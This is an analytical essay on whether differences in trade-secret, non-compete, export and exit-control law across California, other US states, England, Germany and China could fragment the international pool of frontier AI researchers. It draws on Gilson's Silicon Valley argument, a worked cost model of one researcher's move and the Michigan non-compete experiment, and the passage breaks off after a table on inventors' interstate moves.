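# Whether differences in trade-secret and employment law could split the world's pool of frontier AI developers

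## What a departing AI researcher may take, say and do in different countries

Frontier AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the people who do that work. Those people are few, and many of them work outside the country where they grew up. When they resign, trade-secret law limits what information they may take, and employment law limits how soon they can start their next job. In some countries, export or security law also limits who may learn certain things and who may travel abroad. These limits vary widely between countries. A researcher who leaves a laboratory in San Francisco can usually start work at its closest rival within days. In Shanghai, the former employer may be able to keep the same researcher from joining a competitor for two years if it pays the researcher compensation.

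Differences in trade-secret and employment law might, over time, divide the international pool of researchers into national pools with little movement, hiring or joint work between them, which is what fragmentation means here. But different laws do not necessarily have this effect. A law that stops people from changing jobs does not by itself send anyone abroad, and one that pushes people abroad may not affect job changes at home. People also move for pay, visas, family and access to computing power, whatever the law.

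### Trade secrets and general skill

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It needs no registration and lasts until the information gets out. The American definition, in the U.S. Congress' *18 U.S.C. §1839* (2021), covers scientific and technical information in any form, including methods, procedures and code. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) contains much the same tests. China has no separate trade-secret statute. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, protection there rests mainly on the National People's Congress' *Anti-Unfair Competition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), whose latest revision took effect on 15 October 2025. The market regulator added detailed regulations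 on 1 June 2026, which the blog China IP Law Update translated in *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). The United States, the European Union and China have similar rules because all three are parties to the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which includes a common minimum for trade secrets.

Most of what an AI laboratory knows can qualify as a trade secret. Training code is the clearest example. A data mixture, which is the proportions and order of the web text, program code and mathematics used in a training run, can also qualify, even though much of the raw text may be public. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, a novel combination of public pieces can be a secret even if every piece is known. Model weights, the billions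 of numbers that a model acquires in training, qualify as long as the developer keeps them confidential. Once a company posts them for download, they are no longer secret, though the data mixture used to train the model may still be.

The results of failed experiments can also be trade secrets, and they may be as valuable as those of successful ones. If a laboratory spends a month of computing time learning that a design stops improving at scale, a rival that hears of the result saves that month. Article 7 of the Chinese regulations explicitly covers failed experimental data and lists shortened research time as a form of commercial value. Cheng (2026) reported in *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect* that the regulations explicitly protect data and algorithms for the first time. The Supreme People's Court had already listed both in a 2020 interpretation for civil suits, so this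 can be true only of the regulator's own rules.

Trade-secret law in America, the European Union and China generally allows a rival to use a technique that it discovers independently or works out by taking apart a product it lawfully holds. The law prohibits misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. A researcher who copies a code repository to a private drive on the last day has often already committed misappropriation. Under Article 4 of the European directive, unauthorised copying of the files is unlawful whether or not anybody uses the copy, and the Chinese regulations list unauthorised downloads to a private email or cloud account as an improper means.

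The new employer faces less legal risk, at least in California. In February 2026 a federal court there dismissed, with leave to amend, claims by the AI company xAI against its rival OpenAI, which had hired several of its former staff. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), xAI alleged that one recruit had taken source code about a month before starting at OpenAI, but not that the recruit ever used it there. The court declined to make employers automatically liable for what a new hire had taken without their knowledge. In China, by contrast, regulators may find infringement if the information in use is substantially the same as the secret and the suspect had a way of getting it, unless there is evidence of a lawful source.

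General skill and knowledge learned on the job belong to the researcher. The Ninth Circuit's instruction excludes the personal skills, talents and abilities that an employee develops at work from trade secrets, though facts learned there can still be secrets even if the employee has kept them only in memory. Under Article 1 of the European directive, employers cannot rely on its rules to stop people from using experience and skills that they gained honestly in their ordinary work. Article 15 of the Chinese regulations likewise exempts former employees' general knowledge, skills and industry experience.

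The systems agree on the principle, but applying it is hard, perhaps unusually so in AI research. Knowing how to rescue an unstable training run is a skill, while the exact settings at which a particular unreleased model became unstable are probably a secret. But a senior researcher's value to a new team lies largely in a sense of what is not worth trying, which grew out of the old employer's failed experiments. Steering colleagues away from a dead end could therefore count as using experience or as using failed experimental data. Legislators have left judges and officials to decide case by case, so neither the researcher nor the laboratory that wants to hire them can be quite sure beforehand.

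The rules on speaking out differ more than the rules on taking information. The U.S. Congress' *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, which gave American companies a federal civil claim for misappropriation, grants immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The European directive shields a person who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and does not specify whom they may tell. The Chinese exception covers disclosure to state organs and similar public bodies. A researcher who told a newspaper about reckless but lawful conduct at a laboratory would have an arguable defence under the European provision but none under the other two.

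### When the next job can start

A non-compete is a contract term that bars a worker from joining or founding a rival for a set time after leaving. It appeals to employers because they don't have to prove that the worker took anything.

California does not enforce employee non-competes. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. An amendment in force since 1 January 2024 directs courts to apply this to employee non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". Most other American states enforce a non-compete that is reasonable in length and geographic area, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

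The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* also makes a non-compete that is void under California law unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed it. In its findings, the bill that added this section, the California Legislature's *CA SB699*, declares a strong interest in the freedom of movement of anyone whom California-based employers wish to hire, whatever that person's state of residence. Researchers elsewhere can therefore take a job in California and have their old non-competes treated as unenforceable there. A court in Boston or London can still rule against them under local law. Even so, the provision bears on fragmentation more directly than an ordinary ban, because researchers must work in California to benefit.

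China allows non-competes but requires employers to pay for them. Articles 23 and 24 of the National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015 English text; in force since 2008) allow non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technicians and others with a duty of confidentiality, with compensation paid monthly. If the contract doesn't set an amount, the default is 30 percent of the worker's average monthly salary over the previous twelve months, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025). If the employer misses three months of payments, the worker has the right to end the restriction.

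The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security gives further detail in its *企业实施竞业限制合规指引* (roughly, "compliance guidelines for enterprises that use non-competes"). The law firm HSF Kramer dates the guidelines to 4 September 2025 and notes that they are not legally binding. They say that compensation should generally be at least 50 percent of former salary when the restriction lasts more than a year, and that the penalty for breach should not normally exceed five times the total compensation. For a researcher who earned 100,000 yuan a month, a two-year restriction would cost the employer at least 1.2 million yuan, and a breach could cost the researcher up to 6 million. The employer may demand the penalty and also insist that the researcher comply for the rest of the term. The guidelines also say that employers should not, without good reason, write a non-compete that covers the whole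 country or the whole world, which may matter more than the money to a researcher considering a job abroad.

Employers can also discourage people from leaving by making it expensive. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer that has paid for special technical training require a term of service. If the worker leaves early, the employer can recover the share of the training cost that covers the unserved part of the term. By contrast, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026 bans, with some exceptions, new contract terms under which a worker owes a debt or penalty for quitting, according to Nathan and colleagues.

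Garden leave is a period in which a departing employee stays on the payroll but may not work for the employer or a rival. British employers often use it. It is legally milder than a non-compete because the employment contract and the employee's ordinary duties of loyalty are still in force. In a field that moves as fast as AI, the practical effect may be much the same, because after six months away the researcher's knowledge is six months old. The Chinese guidelines favour a similar measure, a *tuomiqi* or "declassification period", in which the employer moves a worker off secret projects before the departure date. Under the guidelines, companies should consider this and tighter access controls before using a non-compete.

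An employer without a non-compete may still ask a court to keep a former worker from taking a new job. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may block the job because the worker could not do it without using the old employer's secrets. In the best-known American case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from taking up a post at Quaker Oats for several months. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act leaves little room for this. An injunction under the act cannot prevent a person from entering an employment relationship. A court that sets conditions on the job needs evidence that the person is likely to misuse secrets, because knowing them is not enough, and the injunction cannot conflict with a state law against restraints on work, such as California's. The act does not displace state trade-secret law, though, so courts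 in some states can still go further.

### Crimes, export rules and permission to travel

Taking secrets can also lead to prison, and where they go can affect the charge. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal offences. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison, and economic espionage carries up to fifteen. Economic espionage requires that the offender intend or know that the act will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, according to the text Sandeen reproduces in *The “New” Economic Espionage Act*. A foreign company counts as an instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or otherwise dominates it.

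China's criminal code has a similar pair of offences but divides them differently. Chambers gives the ordinary penalty under Article 219 as up to three years in prison, or three to ten where the circumstances are particularly serious. The official translation in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Translation of Criminal Law Including IP Provisions* also includes Article 219a, which covers stealing, buying or supplying business secrets for "an overseas institution, organization or individual". This offence carries up to five years, or five and more in serious cases, and no government has to be involved. If two researchers took stolen code to the same privately owned start-up in Singapore, the one from Beijing would face China's overseas offence, while the one from San Francisco would face the ordinary US offence unless there was some link to a foreign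 state.

China's 2026 trade-secret regulations allow fines of up to 5 million yuan, and harm to national interests is one of the circumstances that put an offence in the top penalty band. Xu (2026), in *China's Biggest Trade Secret Reform in 30 Years*, interprets the regulations as covering cross-border infringement that harms Chinese rights holders. If a company's secret is also a state secret, the state-secrets law applies.

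Export rules can apply even when nobody has resigned or travelled. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A laboratory that shows technical files to a foreign colleague may therefore need the same licence it would need to send them overseas. Whether it does depends on which technology the government controls.

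China uses both travel approval, which requires a person to get official permission before going abroad, and exit bans, which prohibit the person from leaving. Unlike a non-compete, which bars a researcher from joining a competitor but not from emigrating, these measures restrict emigration and leave the researcher free to join a competitor in the same country.

The table compares the main positions on non-competes and criminal law. It uses Germany as the example for continental Europe because the European directive leaves non-competes to national law. In England, the rules on non-competes come from court decisions and may change. The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), has endorsed banning non-competes for workers paid below a salary threshold and limiting their length by statute for those paid above it.

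| Place | Does a non-compete bind? | Maximum length | Must the worker be paid? | Is taking secrets a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No: section 16600, as amended from 1 January 2024 | None allowed | Does not arise | Yes: Economic Espionage Act 1996, up to 10 years, or 15 for espionage |
| Other US states | Usually, if reasonable, according to Seyfarth Shaw in 2025 | Varies. Massachusetts (2018 act): 12 months, or 2 years if the worker took property or breached a fiduciary duty | Varies. Massachusetts: half of salary, or something else of value that both sides agree | Yes: the same federal act |
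| England | Yes, if no wider than reasonably necessary (case law, as of February 2026) | No statutory limit | No | No general offence. National Security Act 2023: up to 14 years if for a foreign power |
| Germany | Yes, if in writing and paid (Commercial Code, section 74) | 2 years (section 74a) | Yes, at least half of last pay (section 74) | Yes: Trade Secrets Act 2019, up to 3 years, or 5 in cases such as use abroad |
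| China | Yes, for senior staff and others with a duty of confidentiality (Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008) | 2 years | Yes, monthly; 30 percent of salary if the contract is silent | Yes: Criminal Law, up to 10 years under Article 219; separate overseas offence under Article 219a |

The rows for China and Germany look rather alike, which complicates any description of this as a contest between open and closed countries. California is the exception in its treatment of non-competes.

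### How to recognise fragmentation

If the pool of researchers divided, outsiders would see fewer moves between countries, fewer joint papers and projects across borders, and hiring that excludes people by nationality.

Fragmentation means that movement between countries nearly stops in both directions. Counting researchers' moves is the obvious way to detect this, but the counts can easily mislead. Net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, can be zero both in a country that exchanges hundreds of researchers a year with its neighbours and in a country that nobody enters or leaves, though only the second is cut off. A stay rate, the share of a group of foreign-born researchers still working in the host country after a given number of years, is also ambiguous. It may be high because people are content or because they can no longer go home.

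Joint work can fall even while people keep moving, for instance if companies stop publishing or governments restrict shared projects. Differences in secrecy law may also reduce it. In the eighth recital of the trade-secrets directive, the European Union argued that unequal protection among its member states was "leading to fragmentation of the internal market", because companies hesitate to share know-how with partners in countries where they cannot defend it. The recital gives no figures and concerns business cooperation, not researchers' careers. Still, it suggests that stronger secrecy law does not always divide people. Up to a point, a company that trusts another country's courts may be more willing to open a laboratory there.

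Exclusion by nationality may be the hardest of the three to detect, because employers seldom advertise it, but it is also the strongest evidence of a split. Researchers could move less because of a weak job market or cheaper video calls, whereas a laboratory that rejects a qualified applicant because of nationality directly divides the pool. Deemed-export rules can give a laboratory a reason to do this if it would otherwise have to apply for a licence, but non-competes can't, because they bind citizens and foreigners alike.

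Trade-secret and employment law affect a researcher who moves alone differently from a company or project that moves. A researcher who emigrates alone may take general skill but must leave behind the code, the weights and the data mixture. A company that relocates can take all of these because it already owns them, and non-competes don't apply because nobody has left for a rival. Export controls and travel restrictions could still stop the move. The two kinds of move can look identical in career data. If a start-up moves forty researchers to another country, a database of careers will show forty people crossing a border, though none of them has changed employer. A project can also cross a border without its new researchers moving, as when an American laboratory opens an office in Zurich and hires people who already live in Switzerland.

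## Four views of what legal differences do to the movement of researchers

People who argue about these laws often have different kinds of move in mind. Some think of an engineer who wants to quit and immediately join a rival, and they conclude that a place attracts talent by letting people leave their employers freely. Others think of a company deciding where to put a laboratory, and expect it to choose a country where its secrets are safe. Foreign-policy writers tend to think private law matters little compared with what governments do in the name of security. Many people who study migration would say that pay, computing power, visas and family decide nearly every move, regardless of these laws.

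If free movement or secure secrets attract people, researchers should gather where the rules best suit them or their employers. That would concentrate the pool in a few places rather than divide it.

### Freedom to leave attracts talent

The best-known argument for this view comes from Gilson (1999), *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, which compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies outside Boston. Both had grown up around strong universities. In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley was about 15 percent ahead, and over the next fifteen years it created three times as many new technology jobs as Route 128.

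Gilson's explanation starts from tacit knowledge, the skill and experience that nobody can fully write down, which spreads mainly when people change jobs. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs frequently, so what one company learned soon reached the others, and companies there kept finding new products as old ones matured. On Route 128, people expected to spend a career with one employer, so knowledge stayed inside each company, and the district declined along with the minicomputer.

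Gilson argued that engineers could leave their jobs more easily in California than in Massachusetts because California voided non-competes and Massachusetts enforced them. The typical clause lasted one to two years, which is about as long as inside knowledge keeps its competitive value in a fast-moving industry. An engineer who waited out the full term would bring the next employer only general skill and knowledge.

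Trade-secret law plays almost no part in this account, because it was roughly the same in both states and Gilson thought it a weak barrier to leaving in either. A judge can seldom decide a case without a slow, expensive trial, because the line between secrets and general skill is so blurred. Suits work much better against people who copied documents. Non-competes were easier to enforce. Massachusetts courts granted eight of the ten preliminary injunctions that employers sought on them between February 1994 and July 1996. If Gilson is right, differences between countries in non-compete law should affect careers a good deal, while differences in trade-secret law should have little effect.

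Gilson argues that companies won't drop non-competes of their own accord, even if free movement is good for their region, because each does best by hiring its neighbours' staff while holding on to its own. All of them therefore enforce their clauses, though all would gain if none did. California's ban took away the option of enforcing them. Early Silicon Valley employers sued people who left, and came to accept the departures only after the suits failed.

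The ban was also an accident. California adopted it in 1872 from a draft code written for New York. The draft's notes on the subject discuss the sale of a share in a Hudson River steamboat and the sale of a law practice, but never mention employees. This history helps Gilson's case because the law came about ninety years before Silicon Valley's mobile engineers, so they cannot have caused it.

British founders made the same collective-action argument in an open letter, which Koopman (2026) reported in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*. The CMA likewise calls high labour mobility a "cross-economy enabler of innovation and productivity". The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposes in *Taking the Brakes Off UK Growth* to cap non-competes at three months and allow them only for high earners. Most frontier AI developers are high earners, so they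 could still face non-competes, but shorter ones.

Gilson made the argument more carefully than some who cite it. It explains movement between companies within a region. It explains movement into the region only with a further step, in which employers gather where skilled workers already are and more skilled workers follow. It doesn't require that engineers moved to California to escape their contracts. Gilson also doubted that other places could copy the result by copying the statute. Free movement should help most where each invention builds on the last, as in computing, and less where inventions stand alone, like the ballpoint pen. Frontier AI looks like the first kind, but it is less clear that Britain resembles California. ELA (2026), the British association of employment lawyers, warned that foreign examples "do not amount to strong causal evidence" and that labour-market institutions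 and enforcement habits differ between countries.

### Protection attracts projects

The opposing view is that researchers' freedom to leave can discourage companies from investing in research. If any member of an AI laboratory's team can join a rival the week after a year of expensive experiments ends, the laboratory may run fewer experiments, run them in another country, or divide the work so that nobody knows enough to be worth poaching. Gilson also mentions dividing the work this way and notes that it would make the work less efficient, though Silicon Valley employers do not seem to have tried it.

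On this view, a company can share more with its own staff when its secrets are secure. It can let junior staff see the whole project and train them in methods that a rival would pay for. The British government is considering reforming non-competes but accepts that they can in some contexts support investment in training and the sharing of information, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

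The international version comes from work for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Uncovering Trade Secrets*, by Lippoldt and Schultz, examined trade-secret protection in 37 countries, with data going back to 1985. It found a positive association between the strictness of protection and key indicators of innovation and international economic flows. The background study, *Approaches to Protection of Undisclosed Information (Trade Secrets)*, found especially wide differences in how a company can gather evidence, how well its secrets are protected during a lawsuit, and how effectively courts enforce the law. It suggests that these differences may influence companies' decisions. That is plausible, but the association cannot show that the law came first, because a country that is growing more inventive may well improve its courts, universities and patent office over the same years.

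A government could protect trade secrets strictly and still ban non-competes, as California roughly does. Gilson notes that California's trade-secret statute defines a trade secret slightly more broadly than the model act on which most states based theirs. Evidence that trade-secret protection attracts investment therefore doesn't support keeping non-competes.

Employers who want to keep non-compete clauses reply that a trade-secret lawsuit comes too late, after the rival has learned what it wanted. TheCityUK's *Long term competitiveness* (2026), a response from the financial industry to the British government, opposed proposals to ban or restrict the clauses, citing stronger international competition for investment and talent. Ingham's *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (2026) quotes TheCityUK's chief executive, Miles Celic, as saying that a "one size fits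 all" approach would "risk dampening innovation and undermining the UK as a global hub for talent". In an employer survey described in Mishcon de Reya's *Non-compete reform* (2026), 86 percent opposed an outright ban, although 59 percent supported some kind of reform. Start-ups use the clauses too. UK Private Capital, which represents investors, writes that the companies those investors back typically include them in the contracts of founders, senior managers and staff with specific knowledge.

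All of these are interested parties, since they gain when staff stay. The founders who want a ban are also interested parties, because they hope to hire from larger companies.

Gilson offered a test based on what he called casual empiricism. Companies have always been free to leave California, so they should have left in large numbers if their losses from weak protection exceeded the value of being there plus the cost of moving. Some did move manufacturing and assembly out, but research appeared to stay. In 1998 the Swiss drug company Novartis announced a $250 million genetics research institute in La Jolla, California, whose only product would be intellectual property. Novartis also wanted to be next to the Scripps Research Institute, with which it already had a $200 million agreement, so the example is weaker evidence about the effect of law.

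### Governments, rather than private law, divide the pool

One view is that if anything is splitting the international pool of researchers into national ones, state controls are far more likely to be the cause than non-competes. A non-compete ends after a year or two, and a new employer with enough money can pay the researcher to wait. An order not to leave the country has no such time limit, nor does a government's refusal of a licence because of where the applicant was born, and an employer can't get around either by paying the researcher to wait. State controls can also single out a nationality.

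A similar essay, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, starts from Bloomberg's report that Beijing was restricting travel by founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The essay argues that China has begun to treat elite scientists and engineers as strategic assets and to govern them accordingly, whereas a private-sector researcher in the West "is ordinarily free to leave" for a better post. It warns of an imbalance in which open societies let their best people go while "rivals reserve the power to keep theirs home".

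Pressure from the American side can have the same effect. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* lists heightened scrutiny of Chinese nationals, visa problems and worsening relations between the two governments among the reasons American universities have become less attractive. The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020, and the Australian essay cites American suspicion of Zhu's identity as one of the reasons. If China makes it harder for its researchers to leave and America makes them less welcome, the pool splits in two, even if neither government intended it.

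However, the boundary between private law and state control is less clear than this view implies. The same essay suggests that where the public pays to train strategic talent, Western governments might reasonably ask for cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or reports on later jobs, which would use the tools of employment law for security. State controls aimed at a rival also do little to restrict moves between allies. A researcher in London can generally fly to San Francisco without permission but may still be unable to work for a competitor for months.

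### Law is secondary

People who take this view can point out that school, university and a visa have usually determined which country researchers live in before they sign their first non-compete. According to Brookings, 59 percent of American doctorates in computer science in 2021 went to people on temporary visas, all of whom were subject to rules about who may study and stay before employment law affected them.

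Other researchers never moved abroad. The Brookings commentary describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China and argues that "China's frontier AI is being built by talent that never left the country". It attributes this to a school culture that prizes mathematics, the large number of graduates, and the rise of Tsinghua and Peking universities, which has reduced the advantage of studying abroad. In the data, a fall in net flow caused by better universities at home would look much like one caused by law. People who hold this view would expect stay rates, too, to follow pay and visas more closely than non-competes.

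For researchers who do choose between countries, the Australian Institute of International Affairs cites a 2021 study in which the deciding factors were professional opportunities, lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relations. Employment law is not on the list, though "professional opportunities" might include it. Zhu's new institute in Beijing was, in the essay's words, "lavishly funded". The scientist Charles Lieber, whom an American court sentenced for concealing ties to a Chinese talent programme, has since gone to Shenzhen, where he has resources that Harvard did not provide. If a criminal conviction did not keep Lieber from such an offer, a non-compete seems unlikely to matter much.

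Gilson set out to correct an older version of this view. The regional economist AnnaLee Saxenian, whose 1994 book supplied most of Gilson's facts, thought culture explained the difference between the two districts. In an interview quoted in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, Saxenian described the Route 128 firm as self-contained: "The company was the family". In Silicon Valley people started companies, failed and moved on, and their know-how recombined with other people's skills.

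The two agree that Silicon Valley employers tried suing employees who left, failed and gave up. Gilson thinks they gave up because California law gave them no way to win, and objects that a cultural explanation doesn't show why the cultures diverged. But Gilson also thinks the culture, once established, sustains itself, because a company that sues its former engineers soon struggles to hire new ones. If so, repealing California's noncompete ban today might change little in Silicon Valley, and a new ban in Boston might have little effect for years. That would make it difficult to tell the two accounts apart by comparing places. A much better test is a change in the law that leaves a region's universities and habits as they were.

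### A model of one researcher's choice

Some of the disagreement is about size, and a little arithmetic helps. The value of a move to a researcher is

N = G − W − pL − V

G is the gain from the new job compared with the old one, and W is the loss from waiting to start it. p is the chance of being sued and L is the resulting loss, so pL is the expected loss from a lawsuit. V is the loss from moving to another country, including the loss to any family, and is zero for a move within the same country. Staying in the old job has a value of zero.

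These figures are invented. Let G be $600,000, W $25,000 for each month of waiting, p 2 percent, L $1 million and V $200,000. The expected cost of a lawsuit is then $20,000. With a 12-month non-compete, joining a rival at home is worth 600,000 − 300,000 − 20,000, or $280,000. Moving abroad to escape the clause removes the $300,000 waiting cost but adds $200,000 for relocation, which leaves $380,000. If the clause still applies abroad, the researcher bears both costs and is left with only $80,000.

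| Length of non-compete | Rival at home | Rival abroad, clause escaped | Rival abroad, clause follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $430,000 | $380,000 | $230,000 |
| 12 months | $280,000 | $380,000 | $80,000 |
| 24 months | −$20,000 | $380,000 | −$220,000 |

With a six-month clause, the researcher does best to wait and then join the rival at home. With a twelve-month clause, emigrating is better, provided the clause can't be enforced abroad. Emigrating becomes the better choice at eight months, when the waiting loss reaches the $200,000 cost of changing country. With a two-year clause that is enforceable everywhere, the researcher does best to stay in the current job. So a restriction leads people to emigrate only if they can escape it by crossing the border and the waiting loss they avoid is greater than V. Otherwise they stay in the country, either waiting out the clause or remaining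 in their old jobs.

It is often uncertain whether a non-compete clause will still be enforced after someone moves. Under the 12-month clause, emigrating is better than waiting at home only if the chance of enforcement after the move is below one in three. Gilson describes a manager named Sickles, who left a New England maker of seals for chip-making equipment and set up a competitor in California after lawyers advised that the state generally does not recognise non-competes. His old employer sued in New Hampshire, where the federal court enforced the clause for three years, and an appeals court upheld the order. California's newer section 16600.5 should improve the odds for others who make the same move.

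The lawsuit term is small here, equivalent to less than one month of waiting, which fits Gilson's view that trade-secret law does little to stop people leaving. For this term alone to send anyone abroad, pL would have to be at least $200,000 higher at home than in the other country, for example because the chance of losing $1 million is 20 percentage points higher. A gap that large is implausible for a researcher who took nothing but quite possible for one who copied a code repository. Countries differ in both p and L. Schultz and Lippoldt, in *Litigating Trade Secrets*, compare how owners in different countries can obtain evidence, what remedies courts offer, and whether criminal penalties are available, though a prison sentence is hard to express in dollars.

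V varies even more from person to person. For a Californian working in London who would like to go home anyway, it might be $50,000. A clause of more than two months would then make California the better choice, while a colleague with children at a London school would wait out the year. Long waiting periods may therefore push out foreigners first, especially those whose home country will not enforce the clause, so private law could sort people by nationality without mentioning it.

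The law still matters when a new job pays much more, because each month of waiting then costs the researcher more. If G and the monthly loss both double while V stays the same, the advantage of escaping a 12-month clause grows from $100,000 to $400,000. Compensation during the wait reduces that advantage, since a researcher on full salary during garden leave loses only the difference in pay and whatever knowledge goes stale. But the formula assumes that the new job is still available at the end. One former employee of Google DeepMind, quoted in TechSpot's *Former DeepMind director slams noncompete clauses*, doubted that anyone would sign a person to start in a year: "That's forever in AI". If the offer lapses, the researcher loses all of G.

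State controls hardly fit the formula. An exit ban prevents a move abroad no matter how much a foreign employer would pay. An export rule that makes a laboratory reluctant to hire a foreigner keeps it from making an offer. The model accounts for companies relocating only in that a country with more laboratories and computing power will offer more jobs with a high G. If strict protection does attract projects, it could draw researchers this way even while making it harder for them to change employers once they arrive.

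### What each view predicts

All four views can explain why Silicon Valley has so many engineers from elsewhere, but they differ on what would happen if the law changed.

| View | After a place bans non-competes | After a country strengthens trade-secret protection | After a government tightens security controls | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to leave attracts talent | More job changes and start-ups at once; more arrivals over the years | Little change, unless courts use it to block new jobs | Fewer newcomers, because people avoid places they may not be able to leave | Bans that raise neither job changes nor arrivals |
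| Protection attracts projects | Less training and sharing inside companies; sensitive projects move elsewhere | More research spending and more foreign laboratories, with staff moving inside their companies | Companies avoid countries where the state may reach their secrets or hold their staff | Research that stays put, or grows, where protection is weak |
| Governments divide the pool | More job changes at home; almost no change between rival states | Little change, unless prosecutors use it against foreign nationals | A sharp fall in moves, hiring and joint work between rival states, but not between allies | Movement between rivals that continues after controls tighten |
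| Law is secondary | Little change in who lives where | Little change | A small effect next to those of pay, computing power and visas | Moves that shift soon after a legal change while pay and visas stay the same |

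## Evidence from changes in American non-compete and trade-secret law

In March 1985 Michigan made non-competes enforceable, apparently by accident. A 1905 state law, worded much like California's, had voided them. The legislature repealed that law while reforming its antitrust rules, and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis contain no sign that anyone had non-competes in mind. For *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming interviewed two Michigan lawyers who had written about the change in 1985. One recalled that it was "really out of the blue", and the other that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language".

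Legislatures usually change employment law for a reason, which makes the effect hard to measure. If a state bans non-competes because its technology companies are growing fast and want to hire, job changes may rise even without the ban. Michigan seems to have had no such reason, which makes it a good natural experiment. The change also probably affected inventors quickly. Employers often put non-competes into contracts even where the law voids them, so Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, think it likely that many Michigan inventors had already signed clauses that the change made enforceable. In 1987 the legislature added the usual requirement that a non-compete be reasonable, but did not bring back the ban.

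### Changing employer

The 2008 study used patents to track inventors' careers. A patent lists the inventor's home town and usually the employer, so two successive patents with different employers indicate a job change. The sample was 98,468 inventors who had patented before Michigan's law changed, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that did not enforce non-competes before or after the change, including California, Connecticut, Minnesota and Washington.

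Marx and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in how often Michigan inventors switched jobs after 1985 and subtracts the change in the comparison states over the same period. The subtraction is needed because inventors in those states were changing jobs increasingly often over those years. The difference is the effect of the law, provided that Michigan would otherwise have followed the same path as the other states. Nobody can check that assumption directly, but it is more believable if the two groups followed similar trends before the law changed.

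Marx and colleagues estimated that Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 percent less likely to change employer, relative to inventors in the comparison states. Job changes in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s rather than falling, while they kept rising elsewhere. The 19.8 percent figure comes from a January 2008 draft. The journal version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), also concludes that enforcement reduced mobility.

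Job mobility fell most among specialists. The estimated drop was another 12.4 percent for inventors whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a few technical fields than average. The paper contrasts a C++ programmer, who can work in dozens of industries that don't compete with the old employer, with a speech-recognition scientist, whose likely employers are nearly all rivals. Someone who specializes in training very large AI models is in the same position as the speech-recognition scientist.

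The study's main weakness is that the car industry dominated Michigan's economy. In the same model, inventors at Michigan car companies became 26.4 percent more mobile after 1985, and the 19.8 percent figure depends on separating them from other inventors. The legal change also weakened over time. On a scale from 1 to 10, one of the lawyers rated enforceability in Michigan at 1 before the repeal, 8 just after it, and between 4 and 6 later, once judges "got sick of noncompetes".

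Studies that don't rely on patents have similar findings. Balasubramanian and co-authors compared technology workers in states that strongly enforce non-competes with those in states that don't. According to the University of Michigan's *Locked in*, they found that workers earned less and stayed longer in each job where enforcement was strong. Other differences between the states could also explain this result. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) avoids this problem by using changes in state law over time. It also finds that stricter enforcement lowers earnings and job mobility, especially for the workers most likely to sign a non-compete.

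They also found that a stricter law in one state harms workers across the state line. When the comparison group is also affected in this way, difference-in-differences understates the law's effect. This is probably not a problem for Michigan, since none of its ten comparison states shares a land border with it.

### Leaving the state

Some inventors whose non-competes keep them from joining a nearby rival may join one in a state that won't enforce the agreement. According to the 2015 study, American employment lawyers routinely advise clients to make such moves. Courts in the new state don't have to enforce a contract that violates that state's public policy. The study describes an engineer at an internet-search company in New York who accepted an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. The old employer threatened to sue, so the competitor moved the job to its California office. The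 engineer said the non-compete "is the only reason I'm working in California today".

To find out how common this was, Marx and colleagues counted inventors who changed employers and moved to a state that did not enforce non-competes. They matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in the ten comparison states, for instance by how often they patented and the size of their employers, and compared the two groups using the simplest form of difference-in-differences.

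| Share of patents that reveal a move to a non-enforcing state | 1975 to the repeal | After the repeal, to 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% | +0.08 points |
| Ten comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% | −0.07 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.15 points |

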